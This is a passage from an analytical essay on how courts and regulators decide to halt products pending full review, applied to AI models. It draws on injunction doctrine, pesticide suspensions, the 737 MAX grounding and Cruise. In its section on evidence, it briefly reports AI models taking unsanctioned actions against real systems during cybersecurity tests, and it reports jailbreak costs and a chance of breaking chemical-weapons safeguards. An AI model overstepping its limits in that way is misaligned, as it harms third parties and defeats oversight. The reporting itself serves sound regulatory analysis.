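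Lynch also lists the D.C. Circuit among the flexible courts, but the decision he relies on supports this only weakly. The plaintiffs, a group of pilots, would have lost under a sliding scale too, so the court did not have to choose between the two approaches. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, wrote separately that a plaintiff must show both likely success and likely irreparable harm.

The courts are still divided. The full Fourth Circuit restated the four factors in its Social Security decision of April 2026, and Bray, writing the same year, describes federal courts as using different variations of the test. Critics of the flexible courts see their approach as disobedience to the Supreme Court. Feldman (2011), a lawyer commenting on the Montana case, accused the Ninth Circuit of a "penchant for following its own path" when it applies Supreme Court precedent.

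The flexible tests also differ. Judge Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit wrote that the more net harm an injunction can prevent, the weaker the plaintiff's claim can be. This is close to Posner's formula but is not expressed as an equation. The Second Circuit, like the Ninth, gives plaintiffs two routes. A plaintiff must show either that it is likely to succeed, or that there are serious questions about the merits and the balance of hardships tips decidedly in its favor. The Second Circuit maintains that the second route is no easier than the first.

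Under the error-cost rule, a halt is worthwhile if the harm from wrongly continuing, divided by the harm from wrongly halting, exceeds (1 − P) / P, where P is the chance of success. The harm from wrongly continuing must be more than 2.3 times the harm from wrongly halting when P is 30%, and more than 4 times when P is 20%. A judge who requires the balance of harms to tip "sharply" is applying a rough version of this rule, and should require a larger imbalance when the case is weaker.

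### What an AI regulator would have to show

Before *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), some courts made it easier for the National Labor Relations Board to get an injunction. The Sixth Circuit granted one if the Board had "reasonable cause" to believe that an employer had broken labor law and the injunction was "just and proper", a phrase from the statute. The Supreme Court replaced that test with the ordinary four-factor test.

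Justice Thomas wrote that it was "hard to imagine how the Board could lose" if courts asked only for a minimally plausible legal theory and ignored conflicting facts. According to Skadden, the Court objected to making judges defer to the Board's preliminary view of the facts, the law and the equities. The ruling did not settle whether a strong showing on one factor can make up for a weak showing on another.

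Venable's *SCOTUS Confirms NLRB Not Entitled to Deferential Standard for Preliminary Injunctions* (2024) reports that many employers felt compelled to settle under the low standard, even when they had good defenses, because courts seemed to grant the Board's requests as of right. Venable, a law firm, gives no figures, but the incentive is plausible. An AI developer that expects to lose any hearing on an interim halt might likewise accept restrictions that a full review would not have imposed.

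A regulator that has to ask a court to halt a model should therefore expect to be treated like any other plaintiff. It will need evidence when it files, and a judge may reject its reading of a tester's report. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is unacceptable, the outcome may depend on where it sues. A court in the Fourth Circuit would refuse the halt, but one in San Francisco, which is in the Ninth Circuit and home to several leading developers, could grant it if the harm from leaving the model running far outweighed the harm from halting it.

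Courts apply the ordinary test unless Congress clearly commands otherwise, according to the official summary quoted in ConstitutionUS's *Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney*. Skadden notes that other statutes alter the test, for example by raising the burden or by telling courts how much weight to give a factor. The phrase "just and proper" was too vague to change the test, so an AI statute that borrowed it would probably still require the regulator to satisfy all four factors. If legislators want courts to halt models without a showing of likely success, they should write the lower threshold into the law.

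That advice applies only where the regulator needs a court order. A statute could instead let the regulator suspend a model without one, subject to later judicial review.

### The English approach

English courts start from a low threshold. In *American Cyanamid v. Ethicon* (1975), one company sued another over a patent on absorbable surgical stitches and asked for an injunction until trial. The Court of Appeal refused because the patent holder had not shown a strong enough initial case of infringement. The House of Lords, then the highest court, restored the injunction. Lord Diplock held that the claimant need only show a "serious question to be tried", meaning a claim that is not frivolous or vexatious. He did not want judges trying to resolve conflicting evidence from written statements.

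Once a claim passes that threshold, the judge takes the remaining issues in order:

1. If damages would adequately compensate the claimant, and the defendant could pay them, the judge normally refuses the injunction.
2. If they would not, the judge asks whether the claimant could compensate the defendant for a mistaken injunction. If so, the defendant's possible losses are no reason to refuse.
3. If there is doubt about compensation on either side, the judge weighs the "balance of convenience", which covers much the same ground as the balance of hardships.
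4. If the balance is roughly even, the judge tends to preserve the existing state of affairs. The relative strength of the two cases comes last, and counts only if undisputed evidence shows that one is much stronger.

Lord Hoffmann restated the approach more simply in *National Commercial Bank Jamaica v. Olint* (2009). Olint, a currency-trading business, wanted to stop its bank from closing its accounts. The Jamaican Court of Appeal granted an injunction, but the Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, reversed that decision. Hoffmann said that a court should take whichever course seems likely to cause the "least irremediable prejudice" to one side or the other. The judge considers how serious each side's harm would be, how likely it is to occur, whether money could repair it, and how likely the injunction is to prove wrong. The error-cost rule uses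 these same factors but multiplies them, which Hoffmann did not do.

The two English judgments can lead to different results when a claim is weak. Suppose a claim has a 5% chance of success, and wrongly refusing the injunction would do nine times as much harm as wrongly granting it. If wrongly granting it does 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.45 units from refusing (5% of 9) and 0.95 units from granting (95% of 1). A judge following Hoffmann should therefore refuse. A judge following Diplock's sequence might find that the claim is not frivolous and that the harms favor the claimant, then grant the injunction without considering how weak the claim is.

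English law raises the threshold in some cases. In *NWL v. Woods* (1979), Lord Diplock said that judges should give the merits more weight when an interim injunction would in practice end the dispute. A three-month pause might end a dispute over an AI model that its developer expects to replace in four months. The Human Rights Act 1998 also requires a claimant who wants to stop a publication before trial to show likely success. But this requirement can operate as a sliding scale, because the House of Lords decided in *Cream Holdings v. Banerjee* (2004) that less than an even chance can be enough when the consequences of publication would be particularly grave.

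### The case for flexibility

Lynch argues that fixed minimums prevent many people from challenging unlawful government action in time. He gives the example of a power line near historic Jamestown, Virginia, where a court refused to block construction. The challengers later won their case, but the towers were already standing and the court let them stay. In 2021 the Supreme Court declined to block a Texas abortion law before it took effect. The majority accepted that the clinics challenging the law had raised "serious questions" about its constitutionality, but held that they had not shown strongly enough that they were likely to win.

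His most useful argument for AI regulation concerns access to evidence. Plaintiffs usually know how a decision will hurt them, but the documents that would prove their legal claim are often in the defendant's files, and an agency may take months to produce them. Requiring plaintiffs to prove likely success before they see those files favors the defendant. An AI regulator is part of the government, but it faces the same problem as these plaintiffs if the developer has the logs.

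Lynch also warns of a lock-in effect. A judge who refuses an injunction and then sees irreparable harm occur has a psychological incentive to decide that the plaintiff was wrong all along. Bray points out that any public prediction about the merits can bias a judge toward that first view. An official who has taken a popular model away from its users may be as reluctant to admit a mistake as one who refused to halt it. The lock-in effect is therefore a reason for caution about early predictions, but it does not clearly favor halting.

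There is little evidence that strict tests have blocked many good claims. Lynch's examples show that this can happen, but not how often. He cites a 2013 study by Sarah Morath, who found that *Winter* had only mild effects on environmental cases because most trial courts kept following their own circuit's earlier decisions. At that time only the Fourth Circuit had changed its test, and it hears fewer such cases than western courts. The study is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if every court imposed fixed minimums.

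### The case for fixed minimums

Defenders of fixed minimums emphasize restraint and predictability. A preliminary injunction restricts a defendant that no court has found liable, and requiring plaintiffs to show that they are likely to succeed limits how often this happens. NCLA's *Starbucks v. McKinney SCOTUS Amicus Victory* (2024), from an advocacy group that supported Starbucks, adds that a government agency should meet the same four-part standard "as everyone else".

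The argument for a fixed minimum is especially strong when the alleged harm is enormous. If the harm from continuing is a million times the harm from halting, a sliding scale justifies a halt at a probability of about one in a million. Almost any accusation would meet that threshold, and anyone could lower it further by describing a worse disaster. Requiring a minimum showing on the merits removes the incentive to exaggerate. The minimum needn't be as high as 50%, because requiring serious questions on the merits also excludes baseless accusations.

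The claim about predictability is weaker. A rule that requires likely success is easy to state, but people can plan around it only if they can predict how judges will apply it. If Mosman is right that judges often have no sound way to say who will win, developers can't predict what judges will say either. Rachel Weisshaar, whose 2012 article Lynch disputes, thought that judges could usually predict who would win and that the disadvantages of sliding scales outweighed the benefits of flexibility. But she made exceptions for cases that need substantial further fact-finding or raise a new legal question. Many disputes over AI models would do both, so even her argument offers little support for fixed minimums in those disputes.

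### Preserving options instead of minimizing errors

Bray questions the goal that Leubsdorf and Posner set. He argues in *The Purpose of the Preliminary Injunction* (2025), and again in his 2026 article, that a preliminary injunction exists mainly to protect the court's final remedies. If so, the judge should begin by asking which remedy might be lost. For example, if a defendant is about to sell a disputed painting abroad, the court may lose the power to award it to the plaintiff.

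Bray uses the merits mainly as a "negative filter". The judge refuses the injunction if there is no serious question on the merits, but a serious question alone does not justify one. The judge then considers the irreparable harm that could follow from granting or refusing the injunction, and how much the court will learn as the case proceeds. Bray also thinks judges should accept an order that protects the remedy well enough, without trying to prevent every possible harm before trial. He would like them to set expiry dates more often and to ask the parties which future events should lead the court to reconsider the order.

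The difference from the error-cost rule is clearest when two threats have the same expected cost. Suppose one developer runs a model that may be helping criminals commit fraud, while another is about to publish a dangerous model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. A regulator can still shut down the first model in a month, although people defrauded in the meantime may never recover their money. Nobody can recall the weights once others have copied them. A regulator minimizing expected costs would treat the two cases alike. Bray's approach gives it a stronger reason to intervene in the second, because if it waits, no remedy will be effective by the time of full review.

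Bray's approach still accounts for the fraud victims, because irreparable losses are part of what makes a remedy valuable. The chance of success also matters, because it affects how likely the court is to need the remedy. His approach and the error-cost rule will therefore give the same result in many cases. But he gives no rate at which severe harm makes up for a weak claim, so two judges who accept his approach could still disagree about a claim with a 15% chance of success. The error-cost rule gives them a way to settle that disagreement. Bray's approach is more helpful for deciding which threats need a response before full review, and when to reconsider.

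### One case under every test

Suppose there is a 30% chance that full review will find against the coding agent, and wrongly continuing it would do nine times as much harm as wrongly halting it. Neither side could recover its losses, and the public interest favors a halt. A 30% chance counts as a serious question in this example, though courts have not set a numerical threshold.

The answer can also depend on what is in dispute. In version A, everyone agrees that the agent discloses customers' code, but they disagree about whether the disclosure is lawful. In version B, everyone agrees that disclosure would be unlawful, but they disagree about whether it happens.

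| Test | Version A: is it lawful? | Version B: does it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Error-cost rule | Halt: 30% × 9 = 2.7, against 70% × 1 = 0.7 | Halt: same calculation |
| Fixed minimums (Fourth and Tenth Circuits) | Continue: success is not likely | Continue: neither success nor harm is likely |
| Serious questions (Ninth Circuit) | Halt: serious question, likely harm and a lopsided balance | Probably continue: harm is not likely |
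| Reasonable cause (Sixth Circuit before *Starbucks*, Labor Board only) | Probably halt: the agency has a plausible theory | Probably halt: same reason |
| *American Cyanamid* | Halt: serious question, and the balance favors halting | Halt: same reason |
| *Olint* | Halt: less irremediable prejudice | Halt: same reason |
| Bray's proposal | Halt for a limited time, if waiting would undermine the final remedy | Same |

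Version A uses only fixed minimums. Letting the agent run has an expected loss of 2.7 units, compared with 0.7 for halting it, so this strict test adds 2 units of expected loss.

Fixed minimums can differ from the error-cost rule only by allowing fewer halts. Suppose that "likely" means more than 50%, and that the balance of harms must favor the plaintiff. Then P is greater than 1 − P and Hp is greater than Hd, so P × Hp must be greater than (1 − P) × Hd. If the judge uses the same estimates in both tests, every injunction that meets the fixed minimums also passes the error-cost rule, but some that pass the error-cost rule do not meet the minimums. This bias against halts is sensible if officials tend to exaggerate danger, but harmful if they tend to overlook it.

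The serious questions test does not solve the problem in Version B. The arithmetic is unchanged, but there is only a 30% chance that any code is leaking, so the irreparable harm is not "likely" in the ordinary sense. A request for a pause based on a small chance of a very large disaster would fail for the same reason, no matter how many people the disaster might kill. A judge could avoid this result by assuming the allegations are true when assessing harm and considering doubts about them only when assessing the merits. *Winter* does not clearly permit that, and a regulator could not count on it.

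Legislators could solve the problem by changing what the regulator has to prove. An AI statute could follow the benzene case and treat exposure to a significant risk of severe harm as the irreparable harm. The regulator would then need to show that the risk is probably real, even if the disaster is unlikely.

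## How safety regulators suspend products before harm is proved

Congress took roughly this approach with pesticides. Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act, a company may not sell a pesticide until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registers it. If EPA later moves to cancel the registration, it can suspend the product in the meantime to prevent an "imminent hazard". The Act says such a hazard exists when continued use during the cancellation proceedings "would be likely to result in unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", which means unreasonable risks to people or the environment, taking costs and benefits into account. EPA must therefore show only that an unreasonable risk is likely. It also has to compare the harms on both sides before it can find a hazard, whereas courts deciding on injunctions treat that comparison as a separate factor.

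Judges have read the definition more strictly than its wording requires. Under a test from 1972, they ask whether the product is substantially likely to do serious harm before cancellation proceedings end, which usually takes a year or two. This test is closer to the *Winter* standard than the definition's wording is, but judges applying the test have accepted evidence of risk that falls well short of proof.

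### Ordinary and emergency suspensions

EPA begins an ordinary suspension by notifying the companies that hold the registrations. Those companies can delay the suspension by requesting a hearing, and the Department of Justice has noted in a court brief that nobody else can. If EPA determines that it cannot wait for a hearing, it can issue an emergency suspension, which takes effect immediately, without notice or a hearing.

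EPA first used its emergency suspension power in February 1979. Judge James Harvey of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan reviewed that suspension in *Dow Chemical Co. v. Blum* (1979). He compared an emergency suspension to a temporary restraining order, an ordinary suspension to a preliminary injunction, and cancellation to a permanent injunction. Each of the first two protects the public until the next hearing ends. Harvey therefore defined an emergency as a substantial likelihood of serious harm during the three or four months a suspension hearing would take. He told courts to consider how serious, immediate and probable the harm is, how much the public would gain from continued use in the meantime, and how much information the agency has.

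The evidence in the case was weak. In 1978, nine women near Alsea, Oregon, blamed their miscarriages on herbicides that foresters had sprayed nearby. Ten reviewers, mostly obstetricians and gynecologists, examined the miscarriages and found that the data did not demonstrate a causal link. EPA then commissioned a larger study, which compared six years of hospital records from the Alsea region with those from a control area. Miscarriages were more common around Alsea, peaked in June, and tended to rise two or three months after spraying with the herbicide 2,4,5-T. The researchers warned that this was only a correlation. Laboratory tests had also shown that TCDD, a contaminant in the herbicide, harmed animal fetuses at very low doses.

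EPA suspended the main uses of 2,4,5-T just before the March spraying season. It also suspended Silvex, a herbicide that the Alsea researchers had not studied, because it was chemically similar to 2,4,5-T, contained the same contaminant, and was a likely substitute for it. EPA considered the benefits of continued use nominal, since the suspension would last about four months and farmers could buy other herbicides.

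Dow, the main manufacturer, objected that the study counted only miscarriages treated in hospitals, and that doctors around Alsea might simply admit more patients. Harvey thought several of Dow's criticisms cast serious doubt on the study, but he upheld the suspension "with great reluctance". He wrote that he would not have ordered it himself on this evidence. Under the Act, he could overturn it only if EPA had acted arbitrarily or ignored the required procedure. He took this to mean that Dow had to show that EPA's conclusions had no foundation at all.

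An agency's suspension order differs from a restraining order in who decides whether the evidence is sufficient. A judge decides that for a restraining order, and under *Starbucks v. McKinney* an agency that asks for an injunction gets no special deference. Harvey, by contrast, could only check whether EPA's decision was rational. A regulator that can suspend a product by its own order can therefore act on evidence that would not persuade a court.

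### An emergency order that ignored known costs

EPA used the power again in October 1986 against dinoseb, a weedkiller that farmers had used for nearly forty years. Preliminary studies suggested that it could cause birth defects and make men sterile. The agency's economists had about two weeks to assess nearly one hundred crops. They started with the largest, and one testified that "we flat ran out of resources" around peas and beans, before they reached raspberries.

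Growers in the Pacific Northwest sued. They had no effective substitute for dinoseb and estimated that they would lose $39.2 million in a year. In *Love v. Thomas* (1988), the Ninth Circuit held that the suspension was arbitrary as applied to their crops. The court accepted that the health risks might justify the growers' losses, but found that EPA could not do "even a rough and ready balancing" without investigating those losses. EPA also had no need to hurry, because the growers would not spray until the following March or April. It could have suspended dinoseb for some crops or regions and used the winter to study the rest.

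The court limited its ruling to these circumstances. It said EPA does not have to study every affected region before responding to an imminent threat to health. The agency's mistake was to ignore a potentially disastrous local effect when it already had substantial information about it and had six months to investigate.

EPA canceled dinoseb's registrations in June 1988 but allowed restricted use of existing stocks, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in full in *Northwest Food Processors Ass'n v. Reilly* (1989). A court can rule an interim halt unlawful even if a full review later finds against the product.

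### The 2024 suspension of DCPA

EPA did not issue another emergency suspension for almost 40 years, until it suspended DCPA in August 2024. DCPA is a weedkiller used mainly on broccoli, cabbage, onions and similar crops. EPA gave its reasons in an order in the Federal Register (2024).

The main evidence was a rat study by the manufacturer, AMVAC. A daily dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight altered thyroid hormones in fetuses, although a dose ten times as high did not harm the mothers' thyroids. EPA estimated that some people who handled DCPA were absorbing up to 2.42 milligrams per kilogram a day. In humans, such hormone changes before birth can lead to lower intelligence and impaired motor skills, and a family would be unlikely to trace these problems to a pesticide years later.

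No one had shown that DCPA had injured a child. EPA instead started from the dose that had no effect on rat fetuses, 0.1 milligrams, and checked whether human exposure was at least 100 times lower. That margin allowed a factor of ten for differences between rats and humans, and another ten for differences among humans. Exposure was too high in 37 of the 39 handling scenarios EPA examined, even with the best available protection.

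EPA also examined benefits crop by crop, and cited the "rough and ready balancing" from the dinoseb case. Growers of bok choy, collards and kale could lose up to 20% of their gross revenue. Growers who sowed broccoli or cabbage directly in the field would lose about 1% if they could hire hand weeders and about 9% if they could not. Consumers would notice almost nothing, because other countries also sell these vegetables. EPA made the comparison it had failed to make for dinoseb, though it never expressed the children's injuries and the growers' losses on a common scale.

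AMVAC had already voluntarily stopped selling DCPA in April 2024. EPA considered this inadequate because growers could still lawfully use the supplies they had, and because the agency could not verify the company's promise or prevent it from resuming sales.

The word "emergency" fits poorly with the years of delay before the suspension. According to EPA (2024), the agency demanded the thyroid study in 2013, and AMVAC submitted it in August 2022, more than six years late. EPA then spent another two years assessing the results and discussing restrictions with the company. The delay is hard to defend, but it does not undermine the suspension, because the legal question was whether serious harm was likely during the next four months, and earlier inaction did not make that harm less likely.

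An emergency suspension expires unless EPA begins cancellation proceedings within 90 days. EPA expected a suspension hearing to take four months and a cancellation hearing to take at least 18 months, but neither took place. AMVAC agreed to withdraw its products, and EPA announced the final cancellation on October 22, about eleven weeks after the suspension. This outcome only modestly supports EPA's decision, because the company's experts never challenged the agency's reasoning at a hearing.

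### How much evidence was enough to ground the 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. Investigators did not yet know why the second plane had crashed when regulators had to decide whether to ground the model.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waited, promising in a March 11 notice to other countries' regulators that it would act if the data showed a need (FAA, 2019). The European aviation safety agency (EASA) suspended flights the next evening. Its directive cited a fatal accident whose exact causes were still under investigation (EASA, 2019). Air Transport World reported that EASA described the suspension as a precaution and considered it too early to draw conclusions about the cause.

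Canada grounded the Boeing 737 Max 8 on March 13, citing satellite data that showed "possible but unproven similarities" between the two flights that had crashed, according to The Sentinel-Record's *US, Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash* (2019). About 40 other countries had already closed their airspace to the aircraft. The FAA, which had maintained that it had no data showing the jets were unsafe, grounded them within hours of Canada's decision.

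These regulators disagreed mainly about what had to be shown before a suspension. For EASA, a second unexplained crash of a new model was enough. The FAA wanted evidence connecting the crashes, though not much. Its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cited wreckage and satellite data indicating "some similarities" that made a shared cause worth investigating. The legal condition for the order was that "an emergency exists related to safety in air commerce".

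West Hawaii Today's *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023) reports a government inspector general's finding that individual FAA engineers in Seattle had recommended grounding the aircraft sooner because the accidents looked alike. One of them drafted an estimate that, according to an FAA official, suggested a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. The engineer lacked the detailed flight data to finish it, and managers never reviewed it.

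If the draft was right and the risk was the same every day, each day of flying carried about a 0.5% chance of a crash. The two accidents had killed an average of 173 people each, so about 0.8 deaths could be expected per day. The FAA acted a day after EASA, and by then groundings in other countries had removed most of the risk outside the United States. On these figures, waiting a day or two for data that could settle the question was defensible, but waiting several weeks would not have been.

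The early data also conflicted. AVweb quotes the inspector general's finding that initial information about the Ethiopian aircraft suggested that MCAS, the automatic flight-control software suspected in the first crash, might not have been involved. According to CNN (2023), the inspector general concluded that the FAA had followed its usual process but called that process "outdated".

The grounding order did not discuss the cost to airlines or passengers. It had no end date and would last until the FAA decided the emergency was over. It allowed aircraft already in the air to continue to their next planned landing, and the FAA could permit test flights and flights without passengers to storage or repair bases.

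The full review of the 737 MAX took 20 months, and in that time the FAA identified and addressed safety problems that had contributed to both crashes, according to Aerospace Manufacturing and Design. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* required operators to correct the existing US aircraft and pilots to complete new training before the aircraft could fly again. The grounding was not a wrongful halt, because the FAA did not clear the aircraft to return to service as it stood in March 2019.

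The FAA moved faster in January 2024, after a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, failed on a 737-9. It grounded 171 aircraft the next day, according to its *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). Investigators could see at once which part had failed, whereas in 2019 they had to infer a connection from flight data.

### California's suspension of Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle braked hard and stopped. It then began to pull over while she was still underneath, and moved about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

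California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits on October 24. Its order on driverless testing (California DMV, 2023) gives two reasons. First, the vehicle's behavior indicated that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved. Second, the DMV said Cruise had shown officials a video that ended at the car's first stop and had failed to disclose that the car then moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another agency and received the full footage on October 13. Cruise disputed this account and said it had shared the full video, according to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023).

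The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists several triggers set by regulation. The department can suspend a permit if the vehicles "are not safe for the public's operation", if the manufacturer has misrepresented safety information, or if its conduct makes testing an "unreasonable risk to the public". It must suspend the permit immediately if public safety on the roads requires it. None of these triggers refers to benefits, and the DMV's order did not address the passengers who would lose the service.

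The DMV drew a conclusion about the whole fleet from one accident. Cars that run the same software are likely to repeat a mistake in the same situation, whereas one human driver's mistake reveals too little about other drivers to justify such a conclusion. The department also applied the conclusion to Cruise's test vehicles, although the car in the accident was operating under a separate deployment permit. It did not estimate how often a car would trap a pedestrian underneath it, which is presumably rare.

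The suspension was limited, because Cruise could continue testing with a human safety driver. The DMV had first tried a smaller restriction, asking Cruise to halve its fleet after an earlier collision with a fire truck, InsideEVs reported. But the suspension had no set duration, and no full review had to take place by any particular date. Cruise had to satisfy the department that it had corrected the problems. It could demand a hearing within 60 days, but the suspension would continue in the meantime.

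### Comparing trigger, balancing and speed

| | Pesticides (emergency suspension) | Aircraft | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent hazard, and no time for a hearing | Emergency related to air safety | Unreasonable risk, unsafe vehicles or misrepresented safety information |
| Must the regulator weigh benefits? | Yes, at least roughly | Not under the stated trigger | Not under the stated triggers |
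| Time taken to act | DCPA: two years after the rat study | 737 MAX: three days after the second crash | Cruise: 22 days after the accident, 11 after receiving the full video |
| End of the halt | Expires after 90 days unless EPA starts cancellation, otherwise lasts until a later decision | When the regulator lifts it | When the company shows that it has corrected the problem |

All three regulators could act immediately, so the legal triggers do not explain why one took three days and another two years. The duty to weigh benefits may have slowed EPA, but the 1986 economic review took only weeks. How visible the harm was probably mattered more. A regulator is under pressure to respond to a plane crash that day, whereas nobody can see a change in a fetus's hormones. Many of the harms that people fear from AI models, such as leaked code or help with fraud, are closer to the pesticide case,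 so a regulator that waits for a conspicuous incident may act on them very late.

A full review or final decision went against dinoseb, DCPA and the original 737 MAX. Three cases are too few to show that regulators rarely suspend safe products, especially since AMVAC gave up DCPA without a hearing.

### What a regulator of general-purpose models could borrow

An AI regulator could easily adopt the pesticide rule's focus on the review period. It would ask whether a model is likely to cause serious harm during the weeks or months that full review will take, rather than whether the model is dangerous in general. For the coding agent, the regulator would estimate how much customer code it will leak before testers finish. The 90-day expiry would also be useful because it requires the regulator to begin the next stage or let the halt lapse.

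EPA can also suspend a pesticide because the manufacturer has not supplied required data, without finding any hazard. After an administrative hearing, it suspended the DCPA product used to make the finished weedkillers on this ground, and it lifted that suspension in November 2023 once AMVAC had submitted enough studies. A similar rule for AI would restrict a developer that withheld logs or skipped a required test until it complied. This would address the problem that Justice Ginsburg identified in *Winter*, where a party benefits from never having studied the danger. The argument over Cruise's video suggests that the rule should require a written record of what the developer handed over and when.

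A developer's voluntary pause of its own model is similar to AMVAC's unenforceable promise. The pause may be sincere, but a regulator that cannot inspect the developer's systems does not know whether it is complete, and the developer can end it at any time. A binding order on the same terms would place little extra burden on a sincere developer.

Other features depend on licensing. EPA, the FAA and the California DMV oversee products that need official permission, so they can demand evidence before approval and withdraw permission afterwards. US law has no general licensing system for AI models. A statute could create a power to suspend models without licensing them, but the regulator would begin with less information about each model, and the developer would not already carry the burden of showing that the model is safe.

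The DMV's reasoning about Cruise applies only partly to AI models. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a fault in one customer's copy is likely to affect others who use it in the same way. But Cruise's cars all did one job, while a model can do many. A code leak by a model working as a coding agent is weak evidence that the model is unsafe for translating letters. A jailbreak that defeats safeguards shared by every use would be better evidence for a complete halt.

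Weighing benefits is the hardest part to transfer to AI. EPA had a list of registered crops for dinoseb and still could not assess them all in two weeks. No comparable list exists for a general-purpose model with millions of unrelated uses. A regulator could not omit the comparison, as the FAA and DMV orders did, because losing the model might interrupt medical or security work unrelated to the warning. *Love v. Thomas* suggests a more practical standard. The regulator would roughly estimate the benefits of the model as a whole, and look separately at any severe losses it already knew about or could discover by asking the developer and its largest customers. If it had time, it could exempt the affected uses or give them a later deadline.

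A reviewer deciding whether to pause an AI model would also need to consider what users would switch to. EPA suspended the herbicide Silvex partly because farmers would otherwise have used it to replace another suspect herbicide. If a developer offers a sibling model with the same weakness, pausing only the first model may prevent little harm. Pausing a rival's model too would require evidence about that model, and similarity is harder to establish for two separately trained models than for two herbicides with the same contaminant.

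A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can stop it faster than EPA could retrieve the weedkiller DCPA from farms. Once the developer has published the weights, stopping the model is harder than retrieving the weedkiller, because DCPA's manufacturer, AMVAC, could collect unused product from growers, but no return program can recover every copy of a file.

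## Judging whether the evidence is strong enough

EPA suspended DCPA because of a rat study, and EASA grounded the 737 MAX because of a second, still unexplained crash. Neither agency estimated the probability that full review would go against the product. A regulator needs that estimate to compare with the break-even probability, although a rough estimate is often enough. To make the estimate, the regulator needs to know what the evidence shows, how often the same evidence would turn up for an acceptable model, and how common unacceptable models are.

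### What each kind of evidence shows

Suppose the first warning about the coding agent is an email from a customer who says it produced a competitor's code. A report like this shows only that someone believes it. The customer may have mistaken open-source code for a trade secret, or may work for a rival developer. The email is stronger evidence if it includes the account name, the time and the output, because someone can then check it against the developer's logs.

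If the customer also supplies instructions that make the agent disclose the code again, testers can reproduce the leak to confirm that it happens and repeat the run to measure how often. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. That is 21%, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The rate does not apply to Anthropic's general-release models, because AISI ran the test without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic attaches to them.

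A capability test covers a set of tasks and often several models. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, measured what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. Such results show what criminals could do with a model, but not whether any are doing it.

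A low failure rate per attempt can still mean a high risk over many attempts. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests models for harmful capabilities, puts the chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical-weapons safeguards in one attempt at 1.4%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Some risk remains even when a test finds no failures. If the coding agent leaks nothing in 300 trials, testers can be 95% confident that it leaks less than 1% of the time, but at a million requests a day it could still leak thousands of times daily.

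An incident during deployment shows that the problem can arise in conditions no tester designed. Its cause may still be unclear, and the number of known incidents depends on how hard people have looked. Even a developer with full logs can miss some. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases where its models had broken into real systems, and reported three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth.

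Documented injury is the most persuasive kind of evidence, but it comes too late for the people injured and may not identify the cause. The miscarriages near Alsea were real, yet the first reviewers found no demonstrated link to the herbicides. A firm might prove that a competitor has its source code without proving that the coding agent disclosed it, since a former employee could have leaked it. Instructions that reliably make the agent leak code would be better evidence for a halt, even if nobody has yet suffered a loss.

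### Turning a warning into a probability

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of AI releases are unacceptably dangerous. Suppose also that a warning sign, such as a failed safety test, appears in 80% of dangerous releases and 10% of safe ones.

Out of 1,000 releases, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe. The warning appears in 40 of the dangerous ones and 95 of the safe ones, or 135 in all. A release with the warning has about a 30% chance (40 in 135) of being dangerous. The test catches most dangerous releases, but most of its warnings are false because safe releases are much more common.

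Odds make it easier to add further evidence. Before any warning, the odds of danger are 5 to 95. The warning is eight times as common among dangerous releases as among safe ones (80% divided by 10%), so it multiplies the odds by eight, to 40 to 95, or about 30%. An independent second warning with the same error rates multiplies them by eight again, to 320 to 95, or about 77%. If the second test finds nothing, it multiplies the odds by 20/90, and the probability falls from 30% to about 9%.

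The starting figure, or base rate, matters as much as the quality of the test.

| Share of releases that are dangerous | After one warning | After two independent warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 39% |
| 5% | 30% | 77% |
| 20% | 67% | 94% |

Nobody has measured the base rate for AI releases, because few have gone through anything like a full review. The suspended pesticides and aircraft can't be used to estimate it, because regulators selected them after a warning. A regulator could use a range of estimates and publish it so that the developer can argue for a different one.

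These figures give the chance that a release is dangerous, but the error-cost rule uses the chance that full review will condemn it. The two are close if the review is accurate. For example, if it condemns 90% of dangerous releases and 5% of safe ones, a 77% chance of danger means a 71% chance of condemnation. They would differ more if the review often missed dangerous releases, and a regulator who expected that would have to decide whether to count the harm from dangerous releases that the review would clear.

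### When to wait for a second test

In the earlier fraud example, a halt would prevent $2 million of harm a day if the warning was right and cost $1 million a day if it was wrong, so the break-even probability was 33%. With one warning, the probability that it is right is 30%, which is below break-even, so the regulator should leave the model running. The expected cost of leaving it running over the 30-day review is about $18 million.

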